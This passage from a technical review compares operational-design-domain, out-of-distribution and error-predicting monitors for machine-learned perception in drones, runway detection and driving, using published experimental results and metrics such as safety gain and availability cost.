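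Torens and colleagues instead treat OOD detection as part of ODD monitoring. Their summary describes an ODD monitor with several sub-monitors that supervise operating parameters and detect OOD inputs, but the software in the same paper keeps the two monitors separate.

EASA's definition of the ODD partly supports the combined view, because it includes each parameter's distribution as well as its range. Torens and colleagues themselves use altitude as a simple example of something an OOD monitor could check. Under EASA's definition, the same check could count as ODD monitoring.

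*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates the two requirements in another way. It calls an input "in-ODD" or "in-domain" if the input is consistent with the component's defined input space, and "in-distribution" if it is consistent with what the component is meant to do. "In-distribution" here refers to the designers' intentions as well as the images they collected.

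Dario and colleagues define an OOD threat most narrowly, as an input that is inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. They use "OOD monitoring" only for checks on inputs and other sensor data. With these definitions, an operator can respond to an ODD alarm by trying to return to permitted conditions, whereas after an OOD alarm someone should inspect the sensor or look for gaps in the training data.

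Their experiment shows that these distinctions are hard to maintain. The written ODD excludes fog, but LARD has no weather data, so the ODD monitor could not check for it. The researchers added artificial fog to the test images and treated this as a test of the OOD monitor, even though the foggy images were ODD violations by their own definition.

The broad usage is reasonable in a survey, but in a safety argument it can hide a missing check. If a manufacturer says its car has OOD detection, a reader who follows Hodge and colleagues may assume that the car also checks for leaving the ODD. An image-based monitor would not provide that check for the car limited to Munich. The narrower terms make it easier to see which boundary each monitor enforces, even if some conditions, such as fog, can fit either term.

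### Aligning the two boundaries

Cheng and colleagues propose making the boundaries agree by design. Their first requirement is that every input the OOD monitor accepts should be inside the "human-specified operational domain", which corresponds to the ODD. If A is the set of accepted inputs and D is the set of inputs from inside the domain, the requirement is

A ⊆ D

If the domain excludes snow, for example, the monitor has to reject snowy images, even if the training data happen to contain some.

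Such a requirement is hard to prove formally for a learned monitor, so Cheng and colleagues suggest testing it statistically. The tests need data from outside the domain, which a carmaker could collect by first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature that owners would use in all kinds of ordinary situations. The company could later upgrade the cars to automated driving with a more restricted domain, and it would already have recorded many situations outside that domain.

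Suppose the monitor rejects all of 3,000 independent snowy images. If its true acceptance rate for such images were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

so engineers could say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

The monitor should also reject any input on which the protected network is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues point out that engineers can test this requirement separately from the first. But a monitor that rejected every input would satisfy both, so engineers also need to limit how often it rejects inputs the network could handle.

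For the Munich example, Cheng and colleagues recommend specifying the domain through features that can be analysed, such as weather or the characteristics of pedestrians. This helps an image-based monitor but does not enforce a geographical limit, for which a geofence is simpler. If an ODD monitor already checks position, altitude and speed, the alignment requirement matters mainly for conditions that no other sensor measures, such as snow.

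### Which substitutions fail

An OOD monitor can completely replace the ODD monitor only if it meets the first requirement and accepts nothing from outside the ODD. It fails when crossing an ODD limit does not clearly change the image, as in the Munich example, or when the training data extend beyond the limits, as in LARD.

An OOD monitor can still partly replace an individual ODD rule if breaking that rule changes the image strongly. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor was the only check that reacted to fog before the detector ran. It rejected nearly all images with the densest fog but fewer than half of those with the lightest, so it is a poor substitute for a visibility sensor if the ODD excludes fog of any density.

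An ODD monitor can replace an out-of-distribution monitor only if every input recorded under the permitted conditions is similar to the training data. A narrow ODD brings a system closer to meeting this condition. Torens and colleagues describe their geofence as one of several ways to keep the detector's inputs similar to its training data. However, a faulty camera can produce unfamiliar images anywhere inside the geofence. None of the artificial corruptions in the runway experiment changed the aircraft's recorded position or attitude, so the ODD monitor could not detect them.

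Engineers can write an explicit rule for a known image problem, such as requiring a minimum number of edges to catch heavy blur, but the rule would cover only that problem.

An OOD monitor is also not a dependable backup for a faulty ODD sensor. Suppose the drone's altitude reading is stuck at 30 metres while the drone descends to 10. The ODD monitor raises no alarm. The people below look larger in the image, but the average brightness, colour, contrast and amount of edges may hardly change, so the OOD monitor may not raise an alarm either. For errors that make a value look normal, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* suggests cross-checking independent inputs. On the drone, engineers could compare the calculated height with a laser measurement of the distance to the ground.

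## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output. OOD monitoring is based on the assumption that a model does well on data like its training data and badly on other data. This is often true on average, but models can generalise to inputs unlike their training data, and a monitor that rejects those inputs discards correct answers. An OOD monitor also accepts familiar inputs on which the model makes mistakes.

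Guérin and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and presented it at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2023. They proposed judging a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, rather than by how many unfamiliar images it flags. Work from 2025 and 2026 on larger networks and object detectors mostly supports their view.

### What model scope means

If f(x) is the model's answer for input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the model scope is

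D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect OMS monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set is specific to each network, because two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes.

Nobody can list every input that a model gets wrong, because that would require the correct answer for every possible input. On labelled test images, however, engineers can check whether each answer is right. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, and see no reason to score monitors on OOD detection when error detection is just as easy to measure.

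For an object detector, engineers also have to decide what counts as correct. Dario and colleagues accept a box around a runway only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two cover. They count the whole image as an error if the detector misses even one runway or draws one false box. A looser rule would enlarge the model scope even if the network stayed the same.

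The in-distribution region has no comparable test. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images almost never lie inside the convex hull of the training images, even when both sets come from the same source. In this strict sense, a network goes beyond its training data for nearly every image it receives.

### What a perfect OOD monitor would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how many errors would remain if OOD detection worked perfectly. They used three public collections of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show animals, vehicles and other everyday things, and SVHN shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the original images, and three contained images deliberately altered to cause errors. They tested two networks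 on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios.

Because the researchers had assembled the sets, they knew which images were OOD and could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those. They measured its recall (the share of the network's errors that it rejected) and its precision (the share of rejected images that the network got wrong).

For new kinds of object, precision was always 1, since a network cannot be right about a class it has no label for. But median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios the perfect OOD monitor missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for the other two types of OOD set, and so was precision, because the networks classified many of the altered images correctly.

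The brightened photographs from the same paper illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a test mixes 10,000 original photographs, of which the network classifies 93.7% correctly, with 10,000 OOD images. A perfect OOD monitor would accept all the originals, including the 630 that the network misclassifies.

| The 10,000 OOD images | Errors among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object | 10,000 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
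| Photographs brightened by two steps | 4,480 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Photographs brightened by one step | 1,960 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

With one step of brightening, four out of five rejections discard a correct answer.

Recall also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. They make up half the test in this example, but a vehicle may meet them far less often. If one image in 100 showed a new kind of object, 10,000 images would produce 100 errors on unfamiliar images and about 624 on familiar ones. The perfect OOD monitor would catch only 14% of these errors. Tests with many OOD images can make OOD monitoring look more protective than it would be in ordinary operation.

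### The best OOD monitor may not be the best error monitor

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. Two used the network's features: the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which checks whether feature values stay within the ranges seen in training. One used the highest softmax probability, and another used the energy score. The last two computed these same scores after applying ReAct, a technique that caps unusually large internal values.

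The monitors ranked differently depending on whether they were meant to detect the network's errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer for errors. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. The experiment covered only the classification of small images. For monitors that need a threshold, it used the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, which engineers would not know before deployment.

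*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found a similar split among 22 scores. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting mistakes on ordinary test images. For OOD images, the best score depended on the network type and on how different the images were from the training data. This study also used small images.

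Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested networks that sort larger photographs into 1,000 classes. They used 75 combinations of corruption and strength and two collections of naturally difficult photographs and artistic renditions. Here the AUC measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. The table gives averages over all 77 tests for three of the networks.

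| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

The two distance scores, which come from OOD research, both did worse than plain confidence on every network. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing.

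Guérin and colleagues object to OOD detection as a goal, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that common methods fail to achieve it. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise planes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537.

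Confidence has a different problem, which is that it can be low for a photograph from the training distribution if the photograph contains two objects the network was trained to recognize. Confidence scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. The two criticisms are compatible, because low confidence in the label is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar but can still be good evidence that the answer is wrong.

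Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition based on accuracy, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This could reveal a gradual decline over weeks of operation, but not whether the model's output for the current frame is reliable. Estimating accuracy on new data is also difficult. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten estimation methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes in the data, such as artificial corruptions, but not for the full variety of real changes.

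### How OMS monitors look for errors

Dario and colleagues sort OMS monitors by the evidence they use: internal features, confidence, uncertainty, or consistency.

Dario and colleagues monitor their runway detector with a version of Outside-the-Box. They collect the network's internal values, called features, for each correct runway detection in the training images, and divide these detections into groups. The lowest and highest values of each feature in a group define a box in feature space. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose features fall outside all the boxes.

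Keeping only correct detections makes the boxes tighter. Suppose a feature lies between 2 and 5 for correct detections, but one wrong detection in the training data has a value of 9. Including it would stretch the range to 9, and the monitor would accept a similar mistake with a value of 8. Guérin and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, one of which misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training photographs. Leaving out misclassified training images raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision unchanged at 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the scenarios.

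Like a confidence check, this monitor has nothing to examine if the network misses an object and draws no box.

Shin and Kim's results show that a classifier's own confidence is a strong baseline. Confidence is much less useful for identifying missed objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried to identify lidar scans, which measure distances with laser light, in which a detector had missed at least one road user ahead of the car. The detector's highest confidence score had an AUC of 0.436, worse than guessing. A likely reason is that scans with missed objects tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them gets a high score.

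A monitor can estimate uncertainty by comparing the answers of an ensemble, which is several networks trained for the same task, and reject an image if the answers differ too much. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. It runs one network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off. Both methods still need extra computation, and neither helps if all the answers are wrong in the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that ensembles become worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grow. More data leave less doubt about how to separate the known classes, so the networks disagree less, even about an image from an unknown class.

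A monitor can check the detector's outputs for consistency, such as whether an object has a plausible size and position, or whether it disappears in one frame and returns in the next. Such rules require knowledge of the application. They don't catch a person whom the detector misses in every frame, because that error causes no inconsistency. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies the idea to driving models that explain their decisions, comparing each model's stated reasoning with its planned path.

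Some monitors learn to predict failures from labelled examples. Yatbaz and colleagues trained one on summaries of the lidar detector's internal values over four successive scans. It reached an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single-scan version. To catch 95% of the scans in which the detector missed a road user, the monitor would also have to reject 76% of the scans with no misses, which is far too many for a car in traffic.

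*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares a person detector's features with those of DINO, a separate general-purpose vision network. The monitor learns to bring the two sets of features close together when the detector finds everyone in an image, and to keep them apart when it misses someone. On familiar kinds of photograph, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%, while three OOD methods raised the figure only to about 65%. The comparison favours the new monitor, because it learned from labelled failures and the OOD methods did not. The figure also excludes people in rejected photographs, so a monitor could improve it by rejecting crowded scenes.

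*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out of model scope" in a second sense, for cases where a network's internal values lack the features it normally relies on, such as runway edges and threshold markings. The paper's monitor checks for 34 such patterns and had an AUC of 0.96, but it was tested on distinguishing images that contained a runway from crops that left out the runway's corners. Recognising a missing runway is easier than recognising that the network has put a visible runway in slightly the wrong place.

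Combining two kinds of evidence improves error detection a little. Shin and Kim combine the confidence score with a measure of how unusual an image's features are for the class the network chose. The combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests across five networks, but on ViT-B/16 it raised the average AUC only from 0.8537 to 0.8545. The combination cannot detect an error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class, so an image of a dog whose features match those of a cat would pass both checks.

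### Why reject an input that the model might get right?

Input checks do not depend on the model, an advantage that error counts do not capture. The OOD monitor that Dario and colleagues use needs only the image, so it can run before the runway detector, and the system can switch to a fallback without waiting for the detector's output. An OMS monitor can run only after the network has processed at least part of the image, and whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the values the monitor uses. On most of the corrupted runway images, the OMS monitor caught far fewer errors than the OOD monitor.

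Rejecting untested conditions is also a reasonable precaution when the model happens to be right. Suppose engineers have tested a person detector only in clear weather, and it then finds everyone in its first ten foggy images. A detector that fails on a quarter of all foggy images would still have a 6% chance of doing this:

0.75¹⁰ = 0.06

The ten successes are therefore weak evidence that the detector is safe in fog. Rejecting the eleventh image is a false alarm in hindsight, but nobody could have known beforehand that the detector would succeed on it.

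OMS monitors need the same protection, because engineers measure their performance on test data too. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested their monitor on drawings, paintings, tattoos, bad weather and other unfamiliar kinds of image. On average, the detector found 34.2% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in those that a nearest-neighbour OOD method accepted. The monitor's advantage was therefore 1.4 percentage points, down from about 19 on familiar photographs, and on sketches the OOD method did better.

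This precaution reduces what Guérin and colleagues call availability, the system's readiness to deliver a correct service. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that for mild changes, such as image noise, it is often better to build a model that handles them than one that raises an alarm. The two aims can conflict. In the paper's experiments, training a classifier to give uncertain predictions on a set of unrelated images improved its detection of most new kinds of object but reduced its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

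Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is most justified while a condition remains untested. Once engineers have shown that the detector works in light fog, they can add foggy images to the data that define the OOD monitor's limits, and widen the ODD if it excluded fog. Continuing to reject light fog would then reduce availability without a good safety reason. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs also doesn't catch errors on familiar ones, which is why Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring the model and its outputs as well as the sensor data and the surroundings.

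### Inputs altered on purpose

In an adversarial attack, someone alters an input too slightly for a person to notice, but in a way that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. The ODD monitor should not detect the attack, because the vehicle's position, speed and altitude are unchanged. The OOD monitor may miss it too. For example, if the monitor measures average brightness, changing every pixel by at most 2 of the 255 brightness levels shifts that average by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other measures may be more sensitive, but an attacker who knows which ones the monitor uses can try to keep those within its limits too.

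Guérin and colleagues count images altered by an attack as OOD, while Dario and colleagues class them as errors on in-distribution data and assign them to OMS monitors. The second classification is more realistic for a monitor that checks only general image properties. Checking the model's confidence is also a poor defence, because the attack can make the model confident in its wrong answer.

An attacker can also target the monitor instead of the model. Disturbing a sensor so that its data look abnormal can trigger repeated false alarms, which keep the vehicle from using a model that still works. Lowering the alarm threshold helps the monitor catch hidden alterations but also makes false alarms easier to provoke.

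## What have experiments measured?

Experiments show that input monitors can reliably catch strong disturbances but often reject many inputs the model would have handled correctly. In flight tests at the German Aerospace Center, a person detector performed much better inside its ODD than outside it. In a runway-detection experiment with ordinary images, the ODD and OOD monitors together did little better than random rejection.

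### Twelve drone flights

Torens and colleagues flew their drone over Cochstedt airfield in October 2022. All twelve flights used the same waypoints, but the team varied the altitude, speed, camera angle and positions of the mannequins that stood in for people. On six flights, the team deliberately went outside at least one of the detector's limits (an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, and a camera tilt of up to 10 degrees).

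| Flight | Altitude | Speed | Camera | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | None |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | None |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | Speed |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Altitude |
| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Altitude |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward or backward | Camera angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | Altitude and speed |
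| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape on lens | None |

The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team chose 587 of them at random and labelled the 684 objects in them by hand. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box was at least 50% of the total area the two boxes covered. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that were correct, and recall is the share of the labelled objects that the detector found.

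| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Across all flights, the detector missed about half of the mannequins, and a quarter of the boxes it drew were wrong. Inside the ODD, it still missed about one mannequin in eight. Torens and colleagues point out that a drone could hover over a landing site for a few seconds and check it many times. Repeated checks would help with occasional misses, but less with a person whom the detector misses in every frame for the same reason.

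The paper does not report how many images the ODD limits removed, but the two recall figures allow a rough estimate. If q is the share of mannequins that appeared in images from inside the ODD, the detector found 0.87q of all mannequins in those images alone. This cannot be more than the 0.51 it found overall, so

q ≤ 0.51 / 0.87 = 0.59

At least four in ten mannequins were therefore in images that the ODD monitor would have rejected. If half of the mannequins were inside the ODD, the detector found only 15% of those outside it.

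The size of the improvement depends on which flights the team chose. If the team had flown only at 40 metres with the camera pointing down, the ODD limits would have removed nothing and the scores would not have changed. The combined figures also do not show which limit mattered most. With only one or two flights for each violation, many of the images must have been similar.

The mannequins looked much like people from the air, according to Torens and colleagues, but they stood still on grey base plates. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested the detector's accuracy but did not show whether an aircraft using the monitor would land safely.

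The OOD monitor was tested more narrowly, on the flight with tape over the lens, where only the edge measure detected the blur. The paper does not report precision or recall for the taped images, or how many clear images the OOD limits would reject, so the monitor's benefits and drawbacks remain unknown.

### Counting benefits and costs

A monitor that rejects most images can make the results on the rest look good while leaving the system few images to use. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three metrics that account for both effects. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the loss in the system's ability to do its job.

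In their general form, the metrics use one score for safety and another for progress with the mission, both based on what happens after each output of the model. Engineers rarely know all the consequences of an output, so Dario and colleagues used a simpler version for their runway experiment. They counted each image as either right or wrong and divided by the total number of images, n:

safety gain = (wrong images rejected) / n

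residual hazard = (wrong images accepted) / n

availability cost = (right images rejected) / n

An image is "wrong" here if the detector makes an error on it. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate without a monitor.

The simpler version assumes that every error is equally dangerous and every rejection is safe. The general version makes neither assumption, so its safety gain can be negative if a monitor's false alarms create more danger than its correct alarms remove. For example, a car that brakes sharply on a motorway after a false alarm may cause a collision.

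### Ordinary runway images

Dario and colleagues trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images from inside the ODD. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of other runways, with one runway in each image. Some of the test images were outside the ODD.

The three monitors worked in series. The ODD and OOD monitors checked each image before the detector processed it, and the OMS monitor checked the detector's internal features afterwards.

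Without monitors, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. (Its reported recall of 0.781 implies a slightly higher rate, since with one runway per image, missing 21.9% of the runways should cause errors on at least 21.9% of the images.) With all three monitors, the share of images that the detector got wrong and the monitors accepted fell to 10.5%. However, the monitors also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the detector had got them right.

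The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results. One is the safety gain divided by 0.202, the share of images the detector got wrong, and the other is the availability cost divided by 0.798, the share it got right.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
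| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have equal percentages in the last two columns, apart from chance variation. The ODD and OOD monitors came close to this. Together they rejected about 772 images, including about 164 of the 447 that the detector got wrong. Rejecting 772 images at random would catch 156 of those 447 on average, and 164 or more about one time in five. The OMS monitor did better, rejecting images the detector got wrong more than twice as often as images the detector got right.

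The images that passed the monitors were therefore only slightly safer to rely on. The error rate among accepted images fell from 20.2% without monitors to

0.127 / (1 − 0.074 − 0.275) = 19.5%

with the ODD and OOD monitors, and to 17.7% with all three. The residual hazard of 10.5% looks much lower because it is a share of all images, including the 41% that the system did not use.

Dario and colleagues see evidence that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain came close to the sum of their separate gains. But unrelated random monitors would produce a similar pattern. If one rejected 23% of the wrong images and another independently rejected 20%, they would together reject

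1 − 0.77 × 0.80 = 38%

of them, and the ODD and OOD monitors actually rejected 37%. The result shows that the two monitors mostly rejected different images, but not that either could recognise the ones the detector would get wrong.

Adding the OOD monitor to the ODD and OMS monitors raised the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, so the model was wrong on about 18% of the additional images rejected. It was also wrong on about 18% of all the images that the ODD and OMS monitors had accepted. On these images, the OOD monitor therefore reduced the number of accepted errors only by reducing the number of accepted images.

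Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use. They tested only one set of thresholds. Looser OOD limits would have rejected fewer images, but would help only if the model were wrong more often on the images still rejected than on those accepted.

### Corrupted runway images

Dario and colleagues tested only the OOD and OMS monitors on the images with artificial fog, noise, blur and brightness changes, which the ODD monitor could not detect. The detector's error rate rose in every case, but by very different amounts. The percentages in this table, of wrong and right images rejected, are again calculated from the published metrics.

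| Images | Detector's error rate | OOD monitor: wrong / right images rejected | OMS monitor: wrong / right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Fog, small | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Fog, large | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Brightness, small | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Gaussian noise, small | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
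| Gaussian noise, large | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor was most useful against strong noise. It rejected every image with strong noise, and this lost few correct answers because the detector failed on 82% of those images.

In the heaviest fog, the monitor also caught nearly all the detector's errors, but it rejected 94% of the images the detector got right, which made up 71% of the total. With medium frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors and rejected an even larger share of the images the detector got right.

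Within each row, the monitor rejected similar shares of the images the detector got wrong and the images it got right. The monitor could often identify foggy or noisy images, but not which of them the detector would get wrong. The benefit of such a monitor therefore depends on how often a disturbance occurs and how much it reduces the detector's accuracy.

Suppose 950 of every 1,000 images are ordinary and 50 have strong noise. At the published rates, the OOD monitor would reject 34% of the images the model gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. If the 50 images had heavy fog instead, the figures would be 26% and 22%.

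Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate for corrupted images acceptable because such images are rare in practice. This argument is reasonable for noise from a failing camera but weaker for fog at an airport where fog is common. It also doesn't justify rejecting 19% of the right images when no corruption has been added.

The OMS monitor became worse than random rejection under noise. At the strongest noise level, it rejected 46% of the images the detector got right but only 6% of those the detector got wrong. This is probably because the detector often drew no box, which left the monitor with no detection to check. The result supports Dario and colleagues' decision to put the OOD monitor first, so that the OMS monitor judges only images without an obvious disturbance.

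### Why the flight test and the runway experiment look so different

The detection scores from the flight test covered only the images that remained after filtering, while the results of the runway experiment also included the correct answers that the monitors discarded. This explains only part of the difference between the two sets of results. Limiting the data to the ODD raised recall from 0.51 to 0.87 in the flight test, but the ODD monitor in the runway experiment reduced the error rate among accepted images only from 20.2% to 19.6%.

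The drone flew far beyond its limits, at 80 metres when the limit was 50 and with the camera tilted by 45 degrees when the limit was 10. At that height and angle, a person looks very different from those in the training images. Many of the runway images outside the ODD were probably only just beyond a limit, since the dataset's creators generated approaches by adding random variation around a normal landing. A detector is unlikely to fail suddenly when the bank angle rises from 10 to 11 degrees. The runway detector made errors on 22% of the images that the ODD monitor rejected, hardly more than on the images the monitor accepted.

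The runway detector also had more ways to fail inside its ODD. All the test runways were new to it, whereas the drone's training data included images from earlier flight tests with a similar task. The runway experiment also required a box to overlap the true one by 70% rather than 50%, so a slightly misplaced box counted as an error. The aircraft's position and the brightness of the image may not indicate such an error.

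An ODD monitor can therefore help a vehicle that might stray far outside its design conditions but add little for one that stays near them. Guerin and colleagues warn that their metrics describe a monitor only for a specific model and operating domain, so engineers cannot apply the numbers from either experiment to another aircraft.

### Street images with a fixed false-alarm rate

Another way to compare monitors is to allow each the same number of false alarms and count what it misses. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds that rejected 5% of familiar street images. The monitors used large general-purpose vision networks to turn each image into a list of features, then estimated how common those features were in the training images.

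The best monitor overall used a network called Grounding DINO. Its results for six kinds of unfamiliar image were:

| Unfamiliar images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% |
| Objects inserted by software | 2% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |

The same monitor missed at most 2% of images with artificial rain, in which drops appeared on the lens. The images of real rain showed rain in the surroundings but no drops on the lens. Tests with artificial weather can therefore make a monitor look more reliable than it would be on the road.

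These results are much better than those of some established methods. An energy score based on the driving network's own outputs missed 97% of the images with real obstacles and 99% of those with heavy fog. But the comparison fixes the false-alarm rate on the test images themselves, and a threshold chosen before deployment may produce a different rate from the one intended. *RESCUE* (2026), which tests failure monitors for robots, describes one monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% and an actual rate of 26.5%.

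Keser and colleagues also tested whether filtering would improve a model's results. They used networks that assign a class, such as road or car, to each pixel. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, and tested on images of Indian roads. With the 5% threshold, the monitor flagged nearly all the Indian images as unfamiliar, so rejecting every flagged image would have left almost none to process.

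The researchers instead ranked the Indian images by familiarity and kept only the most familiar. They scored the networks by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. One network scored 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Familiarity was therefore related to accuracy, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised the score by only about six percentage points.

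### Random alarms as a baseline

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) tested classifiers that predicted whether an object detector would miss something on the road, and compared them with a monitor that raised alarms at random. The classifiers used the weather, type of road, time of day, and image properties such as brightness and contrast.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost |
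|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Decision tree | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The decision tree and the naive Bayes classifier performed about as well as random alarms. Salvi and colleagues favour their own monitor, which uses human-readable fuzzy rules, because its availability cost was low, but it was low mainly because the monitor rarely rejected anything. In a second test, which counted only errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, the fuzzy-rule monitor's safety gain was zero. A neural network left the least hazard in that test, but its availability cost was 0.77.

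Small differences between these monitors are weak evidence that one is better than another. The detector is the same for every monitor, so safety gain and residual hazard should always add up to the same error rate, but in the first test the published sums range from about 0.40 to 0.47.

### Disturbances to a humanoid robot

A monitor can miss few disturbances and raise few false alarms when the disturbances are strong and it has suitable measurements. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a humanoid robot with a learned controller. The monitor learned in simulation what the robot's internal sensor readings look like during normal movement. The researchers then set its alarm thresholds using three one-minute runs of the real robot.

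The recordings covered 15 normal runs and 63 with a disturbance, such as a push, a collision, an added load or a motor fault. The monitor was combined with a simple check that each reading stayed within its normal range.

| Monitor | Disturbed runs detected | Disturbed runs missed | False alarms in 15 normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 | 7 | 1 |
| RAPT alone | 54 | 9 | 1 |
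| LSTM-VAE (an earlier method based on reconstruction) | 18 | 45 | 2 |

Fifteen normal runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 32%. The false alarm came during a ten-minute run, and longer runs give a monitor more opportunities to raise one.

Simulation allowed a stricter comparison with many more runs. With thresholds that produced a false alarm in 0.5% of normal runs, RAPT with the range check detected 72% of the disturbed runs on average, while the best earlier method detected 38%. In both settings, Munn and colleagues classified runs by whether something had disturbed the robot, so an alarm after a push counted as correct even if the controller could have kept the robot upright without help.

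## What changes when the monitored model chooses the actions?

When a model chooses the actions, its outputs influence its next inputs. A person detector that misses someone in one frame does not alter the next frame, but when a robot arm reaches 2 centimetres too far to the left, its controller must choose the next action from a slightly different scene. Small errors can therefore lead a controller away from the situations in its training data. For this reason, newer monitors also check the planned actions and the progress of the task.

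### How small errors build up

Engineers often train such controllers by imitation. A person demonstrates the task, and a network learns to copy the person's action in each situation. A skilled person makes few mistakes, so the demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much harm this can do. Suppose a task has T steps and each wrong step costs at most 1. In the situations that the demonstrator gets into, the network errs with an average probability of ε per step. Then

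network's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + εT²

The square comes from the worst case, in which the first mistake takes the network into unfamiliar situations and every later step is wrong too. After t steps, the chance that the network has made at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding up these chances over all steps gives the expected number of wrong steps. For ε = 0.001, the results are:

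| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if mistakes have no after-effects | Wrong steps if the network never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
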